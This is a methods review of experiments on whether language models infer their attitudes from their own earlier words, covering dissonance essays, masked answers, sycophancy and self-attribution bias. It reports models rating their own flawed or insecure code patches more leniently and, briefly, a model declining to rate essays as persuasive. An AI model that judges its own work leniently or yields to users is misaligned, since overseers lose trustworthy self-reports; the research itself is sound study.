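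Lehr and colleagues used the ChatGPT website with its memory feature turned off. They had left memory on in three early pilot studies, and it caused problems in the last one. They also noticed that ratings varied between accounts and days, so they always ran one conversation from each condition together, on the same account and day.

They combined the four ratings into one score, scaled so that the average over all conversations is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. In Study 1, GPT-4o scored Putin at 1.04 after writing in his favor, 0.00 after the control essay and −1.03 after writing against him.

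Study 2 had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half used the same wording as Study 1. In the other half, the user ordered the model to write the essay, using the phrases "you must write" and "I insist". In the table, *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

| Essay | Score under orders | Score with choice | Difference made by choice |
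|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 | +0.39 (d = 0.98) |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 | +0.11 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 | −0.17 (d = 0.25) |
| Gap between "for" and "against" | 1.76 (d = 3.23) | 2.32 (d = 4.18) | +0.56 |

Relative to the control essay, choice added 0.29 to the effect of writing for Putin and 0.27 to the effect of writing against him. Without this comparison, the effect of choice looks lopsided because the choice wording also went with slightly higher scores after the control essay.

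About three quarters of the gap appeared even when GPT-4o had no choice about which essay to write. Lehr and colleagues accept that a general context effect may explain this part. They had expected it to explain the whole gap and predicted that choice would make no difference. They take the additional shift when GPT-4o could choose as evidence that it has a "functional analog" of a human sense of self, but not as evidence of consciousness or free will.

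### How much the numbers can support

Lehr and colleagues call the effects enormous by human standards. Vaidis and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average d of 0.81 for this procedure in people. But d rises as the spread within each group shrinks, and repeated runs of one model on one prompt probably vary much less than a group of students. The shift in scale points is easier to interpret. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after freely choosing to write for him than after choosing to write against him, and his effect on Russia 2 points higher. These are large shifts on a 7-point scale, but far less than five times the usual human shift.

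Running many conversations also doesn't make up for using few prompts. Every conversation in a condition started from the same text, so the 900 runs measure GPT-4o's response to six prompts very precisely. They are much less informative about the effect of offering a choice in general, because wording the offer differently might have changed the result.

The first pilot study gives some reason to worry about this. Its prompts differed slightly from the final ones, and the model rated only Putin's overall leadership. After essays against Putin, the average rating was 2.88 when the model was ordered to write the essay and 2.10 when it was given a choice. After essays for him, the averages were 5.24 and 5.14, so choice had no detectable effect there. The pilot also lacked the instruction to ignore the essay, so the wording of the choice may not be what changed the pattern. Lehr and colleagues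 report twelve pilots. Most supported the choice effect, but a few did not clearly support it, particularly those with weaker versions of the manipulation.

Another possibility is that GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice, so its own arguments influenced it more. To check, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays on the author's apparent view of Putin, positivity towards him, clarity, and how satisfying the argument would be to someone who agreed. They had wanted to ask about persuasiveness directly, but in a pilot Claude would not rate pro-Putin essays as persuasive.

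GPT-4o's essays for Putin were slightly more positive when it had a choice than when it was ordered to write them (6.41 against 6.28 out of 7). Its essays against him were slightly less negative with choice (1.14 against 1.04), yet it rated Putin lower after writing them, so positivity can't explain the effect for those essays. When Lehr and colleagues adjusted for all four ratings, the extra gap under choice fell only from 0.56 to 0.53.

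This makes essay quality, as Claude rated it, an unlikely explanation. It is weaker evidence about the essays as a whole, because most scored near the end of the scale for positivity and clarity, so those ratings could barely distinguish them, and the adjustment can't account for features that nobody rated. For example, an essay written with choice might open by announcing which side the model had picked, or use arguments that bear more directly on the four questions.

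### The objection that these are context effects

*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins, Elson and Hussey, 2025), a letter to the journal that published the experiment, makes two objections. The first is that the context window is not a rival hypothesis, because everything a model does in a conversation, including anything one might call selfhood, depends on the text in its context. The second is that small changes in the format or wording of a prompt can change a model's output dramatically, so there is no reason to treat the effect of the choice wording as special.

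Their other objection is that an essay can shift the model's answers even when the model didn't write it. They repeated Study 1 three times, and each time either had GPT-4o write the essay or supplied one in the user's message. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay in both cases, which counts against explaining all of Study 1 by dissonance or self-inference.

The repetitions don't test the choice effect, because Study 1 had no condition without choice. A shift that appears in both authorship conditions could still be larger after the model's own essay, and that difference in size would be the evidence of self-inference. Cummins and colleagues are right that every explanation here depends on the text. But self-inference and a general context effect are both effects of context and depend on different features of the text, so calling the result a context effect doesn't settle which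 of them produced it.

In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues repeat that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and they present new data that they argue invalidate the evidence in the critics' letter. Their interpretation would gain support if the model's opinion shifted more after its own essay than after the same essay from a user, or if the effect of choice remained when the essay was identical.

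According to the same Harvard article, the result also held for essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi. This makes it unlikely that the shift is peculiar to Putin, but it doesn't show what effect the choice wording has. *AI Through the Human Lens* (Kundu and Goswami, 2025) tested other models with prompts based on cognitive dissonance, but it reported self-contradictions rather than a change of attitude after an essay. GPT-4o is now an old model, so an experimenter who wants to rely on the choice effect should first check that it appears in the model under study.

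### What the choice wording identifies

Lehr and colleagues set the wording themselves and ran the conditions side by side, so we can fairly conclude that changing the prompt caused the difference in ratings. It is harder to say which part of the prompt had this effect.

In one request for an essay in favour of Putin, GPT-4o was told that it was free to choose, that the researchers were short of pro-Putin essays, and that it should argue that he was either a good or a bad leader. In the other, it was told that it must write a pro-Putin essay, that it should argue that he was a good leader, and that the user insisted. Besides offering a choice, the first request gives a practical reason, mentions both sides and has a politer tone.

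Any of these could affect the later ratings without the model inferring anything about itself. A user who insists on praise for Putin may seem to have an agenda, and the model might correct for that when it rates Putin. Or the model may give less weight to any text written under orders, whoever wrote it, because such a text is weaker evidence about its subject. That would be sensible reasoning about Putin, but it wouldn't show how the model works out its own attitudes.

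An experimenter can separate some of these by changing one element at a time. One version could explain the shortage and politely order the model to write the essay. Another could assign the side but let the model choose the title, a choice unrelated to its opinion of Putin. Each version needs several paraphrases, for the same reason a baseline question does.

### Exchanging the essays

The wording of the prompt can affect the ratings directly, because it is still in the context when the model answers, or indirectly, by changing the essay. The experimenter can separate these effects by swapping the essays. They insert an essay the model wrote when ordered to as a turn after the choice prompt, insert an essay it wrote by choice after the order, and ask the four questions in each case. This requires an API or a model with public weights.

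The method doesn't need a separate control for the effect of inserting an essay, because putting an essay back after the prompt that produced it gives the same text as before, and therefore the same model state.

Each entry in the table below is the gap in ratings between essays for and against Putin. Two values come from Study 2, and the other two are invented for illustration.

| Prompt in the conversation | Essay written with choice | Essay written under orders |
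|---|---|---|
| Choice | 2.32 | 2.20 (invented) |
| Orders | 1.90 (invented) | 1.76 |

The direct effect of the prompt is the average difference between the rows:

((2.32 − 1.90) + (2.20 − 1.76)) / 2 = 0.43

The effect of the essays is the average difference between the columns:

((2.32 − 2.20) + (1.90 − 1.76)) / 2 = 0.13

Together they make up the 0.56 from Study 2. If the spread is similar to what Lehr and colleagues observed, 150 conversations for each combination of prompt, essay source and side would give each estimate a standard error of roughly 0.06. An essay effect of 0.13 would be only just detectable, so the experiment should be larger if small effects matter.

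Lehr and colleagues have published all their transcripts, so the essays already exist. For any model other than GPT-4o, they would be off-policy text, meaning text that the tested model did not write, and it would be better to have that model write new ones. The experimenter should also look for sentences that refer to the request, such as a remark about which side the model chose, because these would contradict the prompt after the essays are exchanged. The experimenter can cut such sentences from every essay, but this removes one way the choice may affect the model's opinion.

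If the ratings still change with the prompt's wording about choice when the essay is fixed, essay quality can't explain the change. Self-inference is still only one of several possible explanations, so the next control is to credit the same essay to someone else. The user could say that a colleague was free to choose a side, or was ordered to take one, and then paste in the essay. If the wording matters as much for the colleague's essay as for the model's own, the model is probably giving less weight to any essay written under orders. Under self-inference, the wording should matter more for the model's own essay.

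Measuring again in a fresh context adds less, because the ratings should return to the baseline whatever caused the shift. But in a web product whose answers vary by account and day, a few fresh conversations before and after each batch would show whether the baseline had moved. Asking the question without an essay in these conversations would also show whether the control essay on statistics changes the answers.

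### Dissonance or self-perception

Even if all these controls favoured an effect specific to the model's own, freely chosen essay, dissonance and self-perception could both still explain it. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the theories by turning each into a procedure that a simulated person follows. The language model Gemma 2 plays the person, who has a name, a personality and memories, and takes part in classic psychology experiments.

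The agent based on Festinger's theory lists its current attitudes and beliefs and checks them for conflicts with its behaviour. If it finds an important conflict, it writes three possible ways to resolve it, picks the most plausible, and adds the result to its memory as a thought. An agent based on Elliot Aronson's later version of dissonance theory does the same only when the conflict threatens its view of itself as moral or competent. The agent based on Bem's theory summarises what it has been doing, without checking for conflicts, and then answers questions about what kind of person it is, what kind of situation it is in, and what such a person would do.

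All three agents reproduced the usual human pattern. In one experiment, the simulated people rated some household products, chose one of two to take home, and rated them again. When the two had been almost equally attractive, the rating of the chosen one rose by 1.18 points for the Festinger agent, 1.55 for the Aronson agent and 1.45 for the Bem agent, compared with 0.20 for an agent with no special procedure and 0.86 in the original human study.

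The theories gave different results mainly when the agents first wrote about a value that was important to them, an exercise that tends to reduce attitude change in people. It reduced attitude change in the Aronson agent whatever the value was, but in the Festinger and Bem agents only when the value helped to justify what they were about to do. So even this test distinguishes Aronson's theory from the other two, but not Festinger's from Bem's.

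Agreement with the human results is also weak support for any of the theories, because Matyas and colleagues adjusted the agents and their surroundings until the known effects appeared. They acknowledge this and argue that the adjusting is useful because it exposes assumptions the original theories left unstated. The simulations show that a model can follow either procedure when told to, but they can't show which one, if either, GPT-4o follows without that instruction.

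Varying the strength of the initial attitude is a more promising way to separate dissonance from self-perception. Putin's leadership was a poor topic for this because GPT-4o stated no strong opinion for either kind of essay to contradict. In the first pilot, its average rating after being ordered to write the control essay was 3.98, where 4 means neither good nor bad. A better experiment would measure the model's views on many topics in fresh contexts, then request essays against both weak and strong views. Dissonance predicts a larger shift for strong views, while self-perception predicts a larger shift for weak ones. The comparison should use log-odds from forced choices, because on a 7-point scale a rating near one end has more room to move towards the opposite side than a rating in the middle.

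## Hiding or replacing the model's earlier answer

A 600-word essay adds arguments, a topic and a tone to a conversation, and any of these could change the model's later ratings. A one-letter answer adds very little besides the fact that the model gave it. An experimenter can hide the letter, or swap it for the other one, and leave the rest of the conversation almost unchanged.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They studied when models change their minds about facts, but the design can be adapted to preferences.

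### The procedure

The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, a small model with public weights, and 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities.

1. The model sees a question with two options, the true latitude and a figure 50% higher or lower, and answers "a" or "b".
2. The researchers read the model's scores for the two letters and convert them to a confidence between 0 and 1. They use the softmax formula with T = 3.3, the value that best matched confidence to accuracy on separate questions.
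3. They build a second conversation that repeats the question and the model's reply. The letter in the reply is either visible or replaced by "xx".
4. A new user message passes on advice from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agrees with the first answer, opposes it, or is itself masked as "xx".
5. The model gives a final answer. The researchers again read its confidence in the option it picked first, even if it has now switched.

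The advising model was fictional, and the researchers wrote its advice to fit each condition. Gemma answered every question in all 36 conditions, which combined two displays, three kinds of advice and six accuracy levels.

In one version, the user asks whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 (a) or 25.3 (b), and the model's turn gives b. The user then says that the original answer is visible above and that another model, trained on the same data and right 70% of the time on such questions, answered a. The user invites the model to change its answer. In the hidden version, "xx" replaces the b, and the user tells the model about the replacement.

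The visible letter adds no information about latitude, because the same weights produced it from the same question. If the model only reported stored information, its confidence would stay the same from start to end unless the advice changed it.

### What Gemma did

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its earlier answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. Showing the earlier answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21. Kumaran and colleagues call this a *choice-supportive bias*, psychologists' term for people's tendency to favour an option because they chose it.

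Those two percentages average over the three kinds of advice, and most of the gap comes from opposing advice. When the advice opposed its first answer, Gemma switched in 85.0% of cases with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it shown. Without opposing advice, it never switched when its answer was shown. The cleanest comparison is between the two conditions with masked advice, where the switch rate was zero with the answer shown and, by subtraction, roughly 12% with it hidden. Average confidence stayed the same when the answer was hidden and rose by 0.21 when it was shown.

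The advice also shows how strongly the rest of the context can move the model. If a model starts with confidence p in its answer and an adviser with accuracy q disagrees, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q)

For example, a confidence of 0.8 should fall to 0.63 when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. With its answer hidden, Gemma moved 2.58 times as far as this rule prescribes after opposing advice, and 1.10 times as far after supporting advice. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than chance and should have no influence, but Gemma still switched more than half the time after such advice unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. Because the first answer was hidden, self-inference from it can't explain this, but compliance or a general context effect can. In a less careful design, either could easily obscure a small effect of self-inference.

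### Is the model just copying?

A model that copied the letter from its earlier turn without rereading the question would also seem reluctant to change its mind. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task the model always got right. In one condition, they showed the model the wrong answer in place of its own. If it were only copying, it would keep the wrong answer as often as the right one. The model abandoned the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, but changed its own answer in only 8.8% when that was shown, so it must have processed the question again.

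This is good evidence against plain copying but weaker evidence against partial copying. In the formula L = s + c·e, an easy arithmetic question has a very large s, so the model can override the inserted letter even if c is large. The model also kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, on a task where it otherwise made no mistakes. The 74.5% figure is an average over all the kinds of advice, some of which pointed to the right number. If the model's preferences for poems and code are nearly equal, s is small and a little copying could decide the answer, so a preference experiment needs its own copying control.

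Another possibility is that text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues put 400 invented cities and their latitudes into the prompt, so that the earlier answer and the facts needed to check it were both in the context. The effect persisted: the model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases with the earlier answer hidden and 17.2% with it shown. The preprint is inconsistent about whether the effect was significantly smaller than in the main experiment.

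### Crediting the answer to another model

Neither of these controls rules out a general context effect, in which the model leans towards any answer it can see. In a further experiment, the user told the model that the original answer came from a different model of similar size. The model then changed that answer 31.3% of the time when the answer was hidden and 33.2% of the time when it was shown, which is not a significant difference.

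The lean toward the earlier answer disappeared when the prompt credited that answer to another source, whereas a general context effect would have stayed the same size. This is the best evidence in the study that the answer mattered because the prompt presented it as the model's own. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency. They also suggest that the model treats its visible answer as a proxy for the evidence that produced it. This second explanation is close to Bem's, applied to knowledge instead of liking, since the model would infer from its answer that it had a reason to give it.

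However, this comparison is flawed because the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, while the original prompt included no such warning about Gemma's own answer. Such warnings probably matter. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models a false claim about a question they could answer correctly. The models adopted the claim more often when the stated accuracy of its source was higher, even if they had already answered. Gemma may therefore have ignored the other model's answer because of the warning. A fairer test would state the same accuracy for Gemma and the other model, perhaps 75%, which is roughly Gemma's accuracy on these questions.

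The published wording also changes only the user's message. The letter apparently stayed in the model's turn while the user credited it to someone else, so the user's statement and the letter's position gave conflicting cues about who wrote it. Measuring the effect of each cue separately requires a different design.

### Other models, and the effect of the mask

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main experiment on four other models, and three of them showed the same bias. The fourth, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, switched more often after advice that agreed with it (47.2%) than after advice that opposed it (33.7%). They concluded that it couldn't follow advice in this task and didn't analyze it further.

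| Model | Drop in changes of mind when the answer is shown | Switched after opposing advice (hidden / shown) | Change in confidence with masked advice (hidden / shown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% / 39.2% | 0.00 / +0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% / 39.2% | −0.08 / +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% / 83.8% | −0.15 / +0.14 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% / 36.2% | not available |

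When the advice was masked, GPT-4o changed its answer 0.7% of the time if that answer was visible and 35.2% of the time if it was hidden. When the advice opposed its answer, GPT-4o usually switched whether or not the answer was visible, so a test that used only opposing advice would have found hardly any bias toward keeping a visible answer.

The last column shows that, for GPT-4o, about half of the gap in confidence comes from a fall when the answer was hidden. Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, since the model picked the option that looked better on the first wording, and a second wording won't favour it in quite the same way. But the mask may also contribute, because "xx" is a strange thing for a model to find in its own turn. A note that the answer has been replaced, followed by an invitation to change it, could also suggest that the answer was wrong. The difference between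 shown and hidden would then mix the effect of seeing the answer with the effect of seeing a mask.

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) used a more natural placeholder, the reply "I have noted the question." For the three models tested, scores after this reply were within one question of the scores in a fresh context: 33 and 32 out of 34, 42 and 41 out of 46, and 30 and 29 out of 31. These samples are small, but they give no sign that the placeholder itself affected the scores.

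Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced every assistant turn except the last with "Acknowledged" in conversations where a user revealed a task bit by bit. To check whether the shorter history was responsible for the effect, they also repeated the word until it matched the length of the original turn. On the same 264 conversations, the short and long versions raised the final score by 0.069 and 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1, so length made no visible difference. The effect of the replacement varied a lot between models. In the full set of 2,973 conversations, it improved the average score slightly but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's by 0.149. Experimenters should therefore test whether a placeholder is neutral for the model they are studying.

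The models in Kumaran and colleagues' preprint are now old. A journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, and anyone relying on exact figures should check them against it. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that newer models still respond to advice, but to very different degrees. Claude Opus 5 adopted a position 21% of the time when the user endorsed it and 27% when a credible source did, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Shapira and colleagues did not hide the models' earlier answers, so their experiment doesn't test whether the show-and-hide result holds for newer models.

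### Replacing one token

An experimenter can avoid the mask by comparing two visible answers. Armstrong (2026) did this with 22 open-weight models in *Written Once, Read Differently*. Each conversation starts with a yes/no question, such as whether chess is a sport. Armstrong sets the model's reply to "Yes" in one copy and "No" in the other, then asks a different question, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The two copies differ in only one token, so that token must cause any difference in the second answer. In the formula, the log-odds after the two replies are s + c and s − c. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2c, so the stored lean, s, cancels out.

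The inserted word changed the probability of a second "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow instructions), a first "Yes" made a second one less likely for most pairs of questions, whereas copying the word would always make it more likely. Some of this decrease is probably sensible, since chess is less obviously "mainly a hobby" if it is a sport.

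The direction of the first answer's effect on the second also depended on the role in the system message. Armstrong's main prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the first answer shifted the second in the same direction for 12% of pairs under that prompt and 81% under an ordinary assistant prompt. The survey version therefore measures how a model keeps an invented respondent consistent, which is persona inference as much as self-inference. A study of the assistant's own preferences should use the assistant prompt and add a condition that attributes the first answer to someone else.

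### Adapting the design to preferences

A latitude question has a right answer, and a model can become more confident that it was right without liking anything more. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues came closer to liking when they looked for choice-supportive bias in 19 models, with memory and evaluation tasks adapted from studies of people. For a choice such as poems or code, the following version keeps the useful parts of Kumaran and colleagues' design and borrows Armstrong's one-token change:

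1. Measure s in fresh contexts for many pairs of options, and keep both near-ties and firm preferences.
2. Ask for a choice. Set the model's reply to "poems" in one copy of the conversation and "code" in another.
3. Ask a new question that depends on the same preference but needs different words, such as whether the model would rather spend its next task on a sonnet or a bug. Don't mention the earlier answer or invite the model to change it.
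4. Run a third copy with a neutral reply, and a fourth without the first exchange.
5. Repeat the first two copies with the answer credited to another model, and describe both authors in the same way.

A test of preferences can leave out the advice, because a preference can't be correct or incorrect. Kumaran and colleagues used the advice to produce changes of mind that they could count, but a preference test can measure log-odds instead, which can shift even when the final choice stays the same.

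Suppose the log-odds of the option that fits a taste for poems are 2.6 after "poems", −1.0 after "code" and 0.3 after the neutral reply. Half the difference between the first two gives c = 1.8, and their average gives s = 0.8. The neutral reply therefore shifted the log-odds by −0.5. Comparing shown with hidden answers would have given an effect of 2.3 for "poems" and 1.3 for "code", and only by replacing the answer can we tell that the neutral reply caused this difference. These estimates assume that "poems" and "code" shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions. The fourth copy provides a check, because its log-odds should also be near 0.8 if the first exchange matters only through the answer.

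When the model has only a slight preference, the experimenter may not need to insert a different answer. If the model favours poems over code 60% to 40% and answers at temperature 1, sampling will produce "code" in about 40% of runs. All the runs are in the same state until that token, so the draw works like random assignment. The model also generates every word of its own turn, so its later behaviour can't be a reaction to inserted text.

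The log-odds of a new choice are a safer measure than the strength of preference a model states. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models how confident they were in an answer and later let them stand by it or withdraw it. Stated confidence predicted that later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while confidence from token probabilities predicted the two about equally well. If stated strength of preference behaves the same way, showing a model its earlier choice could raise the strength it reports by making it more willing to stand by that choice, without changing which option it would pick in a new task.

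Token probabilities are less reliable for models that reason before answering. In four of the seven comparisons that Kumaran could make on such models, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers less well than stated confidence did. For these models, the experimenter should count choices over repeated samples, as for the baseline.

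## Crediting the same text to the model, the user or another writer

Removing or replacing a model's earlier answer measures c, the total effect of that answer. To separate self-inference from a general context effect, the most direct change an experimenter can make to the conversation is to keep the words and change only their apparent author.

The text's pull has two parts, c = g + a, where g is the pull it has whoever wrote it and a is the extra pull it has as the model's own. Changing the apparent author is an attempt to measure a alone, but it nearly always changes something else too.

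### Ways to change the apparent author

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. Attribution is *explicit* when the prompt states who wrote the text, and *implicit* when the structure of the conversation implies it, for example because the text is in the assistant's turn.

| Method | Example | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence names the author | "You wrote this" or "another model wrote this" | The wording, and any hint about how reliable the writer is. The sentence may also contradict the visible conversation. |
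| The text moves between the assistant's turn and the user's | The same essay as a reply or as part of a question | Its position, the request around it, and the pressure to agree with the user |
| The user quotes a third party | "A colleague wrote the following" | The phrasing of the quotation, the colleague's apparent expertise, and the user's apparent reason for quoting it |

Moving an opinion into the user's turn is a poor control on its own, because the user then appears to hold that opinion. Suppose a text raises the log-odds of the model expressing the opinion by 0.5 when credited to the model, and also by 0.5 when credited to the user, because the model goes along with the user. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that authorship doesn't matter. Crediting the text to a third party avoids this problem.

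Attribution experiments need separate controls for position and wording. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), the same wrong answer comes either from a "verified source", in a note before the question, or from a user who claims to be an expert, after the question. Because these prompts differ in attribution, wording and position, the study adds two versions. One puts the speaker's identity and the claim in separate fields and changes only the identity. The other keeps the wording and moves the hint. Adding any user turn also changes the input, whatever the turn contains, so *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) compares no added turn, a neutral one and a biased one. An attribution experiment can likewise put an irrelevant text in each position to measure the effect of the format.

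### The same code in the assistant's turn and the user's turn

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their main test, a model wrote a patch (a proposed change to a program) for a real bug report, and then someone asked for a rating of its correctness out of 10. The request took one of three forms:

- In the baseline, a new conversation presented the patch in the user's turn as a proposed solution.
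- In the previous-turn format, the patch stood in the assistant's turn and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

Separately, they varied who had actually written the patch. The model's own (on-policy) patch could appear in the user's turn, or another model's (off-policy) patch could appear in the assistant's turn.

The software project's tests showed which patches worked, so Khullar and colleagues could check how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half.

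| Where the patch stood | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|
| User's turn (baseline) | 0.99 | – |
| Assistant's previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn as the rating | 0.89 | 0.99 |

At 0.99, the model misranks about one pair in a hundred, and at 0.89 about one in nine. The separation got worse because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working patches.

The follow-up format alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the user's turn and the assistant's turn. If models were just more lenient when answering a follow-up question than a fresh request, another model's patch should have gained as much from the follow-up format, and it mostly didn't. A general preference for their own style doesn't explain the gap either, since the style was the same in both turns. The models were also able to find their own mistakes, since they scored 0.99 in the baseline, where the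 patch was in the user's turn.

The comparison of on-policy and off-policy values that Khullar and colleagues plot has a weakness. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both rate GPT-5's patches, so the two values differ in which model is rating as well as in whether that model wrote the patch. Khullar and colleagues also had each model rate patches from every model, and the increase was concentrated where models rated their own.

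Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in the user's turn and told them that they had written the patches, that another model had, or nothing about the author. These labels had little effect: each model's average risk ratings were typically within 0.5 points of each other on a 10-point scale. The effect was much larger when a patch appeared in the model's own turn and the model had really written it, and the model then gave clearly lower risk ratings.

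### When the text is someone else's

Placing an essay in a model's own turn doesn't always make the model more lenient towards it. Khullar and colleagues compared how harmful each model found the same text with and without self-attribution. They took the essays and actions from existing collections of ethical scenarios and dilemmas, so all of this text was off-policy. On average, seven of the ten models judged the text more harshly when it was presented as their own. Counting a more lenient rating as positive, the average shift ranged from +0.74 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to −2.42 for Gemma 3 27B. Khullar and colleagues write that self-favouring shifts were more common, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. A model may distance itself from unfamiliar and dubious text that appears in its own turn, though the experiment didn't test this.

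Placement can also have a large effect on off-policy text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors, such as "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the assistant's reply. Tsui measured the gap as the relative drop in accuracy when the error was in the reply instead of the user's message, so a drop from 80% to 20% would be a gap of 75%. The gap averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without built-in reasoning. Reasoning models had a small or even negative gap.

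Tsui notes that role and position cannot vary separately in this design, and so makes claims only about conversational role, not authorship. Moving a wrong answer from the user's turn to the model's own turn also changes the task. The model has to write some reply to a user's wrong answer, but it can stop after one in its own turn without forming an opinion about it.

Models may go along with their earlier turns because they saw few assistants correct themselves in training, rather than because they concluded anything about what they believe or like. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in the example conversations that developers use to train assistants. The typical example contained none in ordinary chat collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. After further training on 5,306 reasoning examples, one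 Llama model's gap shrank by 76%.

Khullar and colleagues' results are a reason for preference experiments to use text that the tested model wrote. A model that draws inferences from its own words could still show no self-attribution effect, or a reversed one, if the inserted essay came from another model.

A model rarely argues for the option it disfavours, so on-policy text for that option is hard to obtain. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, obtained some by repeated sampling. They asked each model 21 times for a verdict on each of 240 moral vignettes, and for 26 to 50 vignettes per model, at least some answers took the minority side. Where sampling produces no such answers, the experimenter can ask the model to write a justification for the verdict it rejects.

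Requested text of this kind seems to affect a model's next answer about as much as spontaneous text. If a model gives a verdict 20% of the time and its previous answer has no effect, asking again should produce the other verdict 80% of the time. Huang and Zhang found that, with no pressure from the user, the actual switch rate was 0.42 times the expected rate after a spontaneous minority answer and 0.40 times after a requested justification of the same length. In the example, the 80% would fall to about 33%. After a verdict without reasons, the ratio was 0.53. The text stayed in the assistant's turn throughout, so these figures measure the total effect of an earlier answer, g + a, and don't show how much of it depends on authorship.

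### Crediting a moral view by label alone

Opinions are a better test than code, because whether code has bugs doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. As described earlier, Cummins and colleagues moved an essay about Putin between GPT-4o and the user and found a shift in both cases. Wang and Koch (2026) compared three sources in *Beyond Sycophancy*. They asked eight models to answer 78 moral dilemmas on a 7-point scale and recorded each model's most probable answer. Then they presented each dilemma again, adding a sentence that said the model, the user or another AI had previously chosen a different point on the scale. They counted a model as adopting this planted position if it became more probable than the model's original answer.

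| Model | Credited to the model | Credited to the user | Credited to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |

No model adopted a position more often when it was attributed to the user than when it was attributed to the model itself. This is evidence against the models simply agreeing with the user, since that effect should be strongest when the position is the user's. The models could still have been complying in another way, because a user who mentions the model's previous answer and then asks the same question may seem to want the same answer again. A model could give that answer without changing its view of the dilemma.

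The exact wording mattered too. The sentence about the model's own answer began "Note that your previous answer was", so Wang and Koch tested it on 20 of the dilemmas without "Note that", without "your" and without either. From results pooled over four models, they conclude that "your" is responsible for the effect. That fits Qwen-3.7-Max, which adopted the position in 36% of cases with "your" alone and 10% with neither. For GPT-4o, the rate was 81% with both, 24% with "your" alone, 13% with "Note that" alone and 11% with neither, so most of the effect required both. The wording made little difference to the two GPT-5.4 models.

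A third party isn't automatically a neutral reference point. In the version with neither element, the sentence mentioned only "an earlier response", and GPT-5.4-mini adopted that position in 23% of cases. It adopted a position credited to another AI in 8% of cases and one presented as its own in 19%. Presenting the position as the model's own seems to raise adoption by 11 or 12 points compared with crediting it to another AI. It doesn't raise adoption compared with naming no author, so the difference comes from the model adopting the other AI's position less often. An experiment should include both controls, another AI and no named author.

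Wang and Koch then repeated the planted position and added an argument for the model's original answer. In the cases where GPT-4o had adopted the planted position, it kept that position about 24% of the time, with no detectable difference between supposed authors. But these cases aren't comparable across authors, because GPT-4o adopted another AI's position in only 17% of trials, presumably those where it was easiest to persuade.

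### Why labels work in some experiments and not in others

Khullar and colleagues found that labels saying who wrote a text had little effect. Wang and Koch found large effects in older models, and Kumaran and colleagues found that crediting Gemma's visible answer to another model removed Gemma's tendency to keep that answer. These results may be compatible, because the labels served different purposes.

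Khullar and colleagues kept the patch in the user's turn and varied the label, to test whether a label can create a self-attribution effect. Nothing in the conversation supported the label that credited the model, because the model had not written the patch in any earlier turn. Kumaran and colleagues left the answer in the assistant's turn and tested whether a label can cancel the effect. A model could treat text in the assistant's turns as its own by default, stop doing so when a label credits someone else, and still be little affected by a label that credits it with text from outside those turns.

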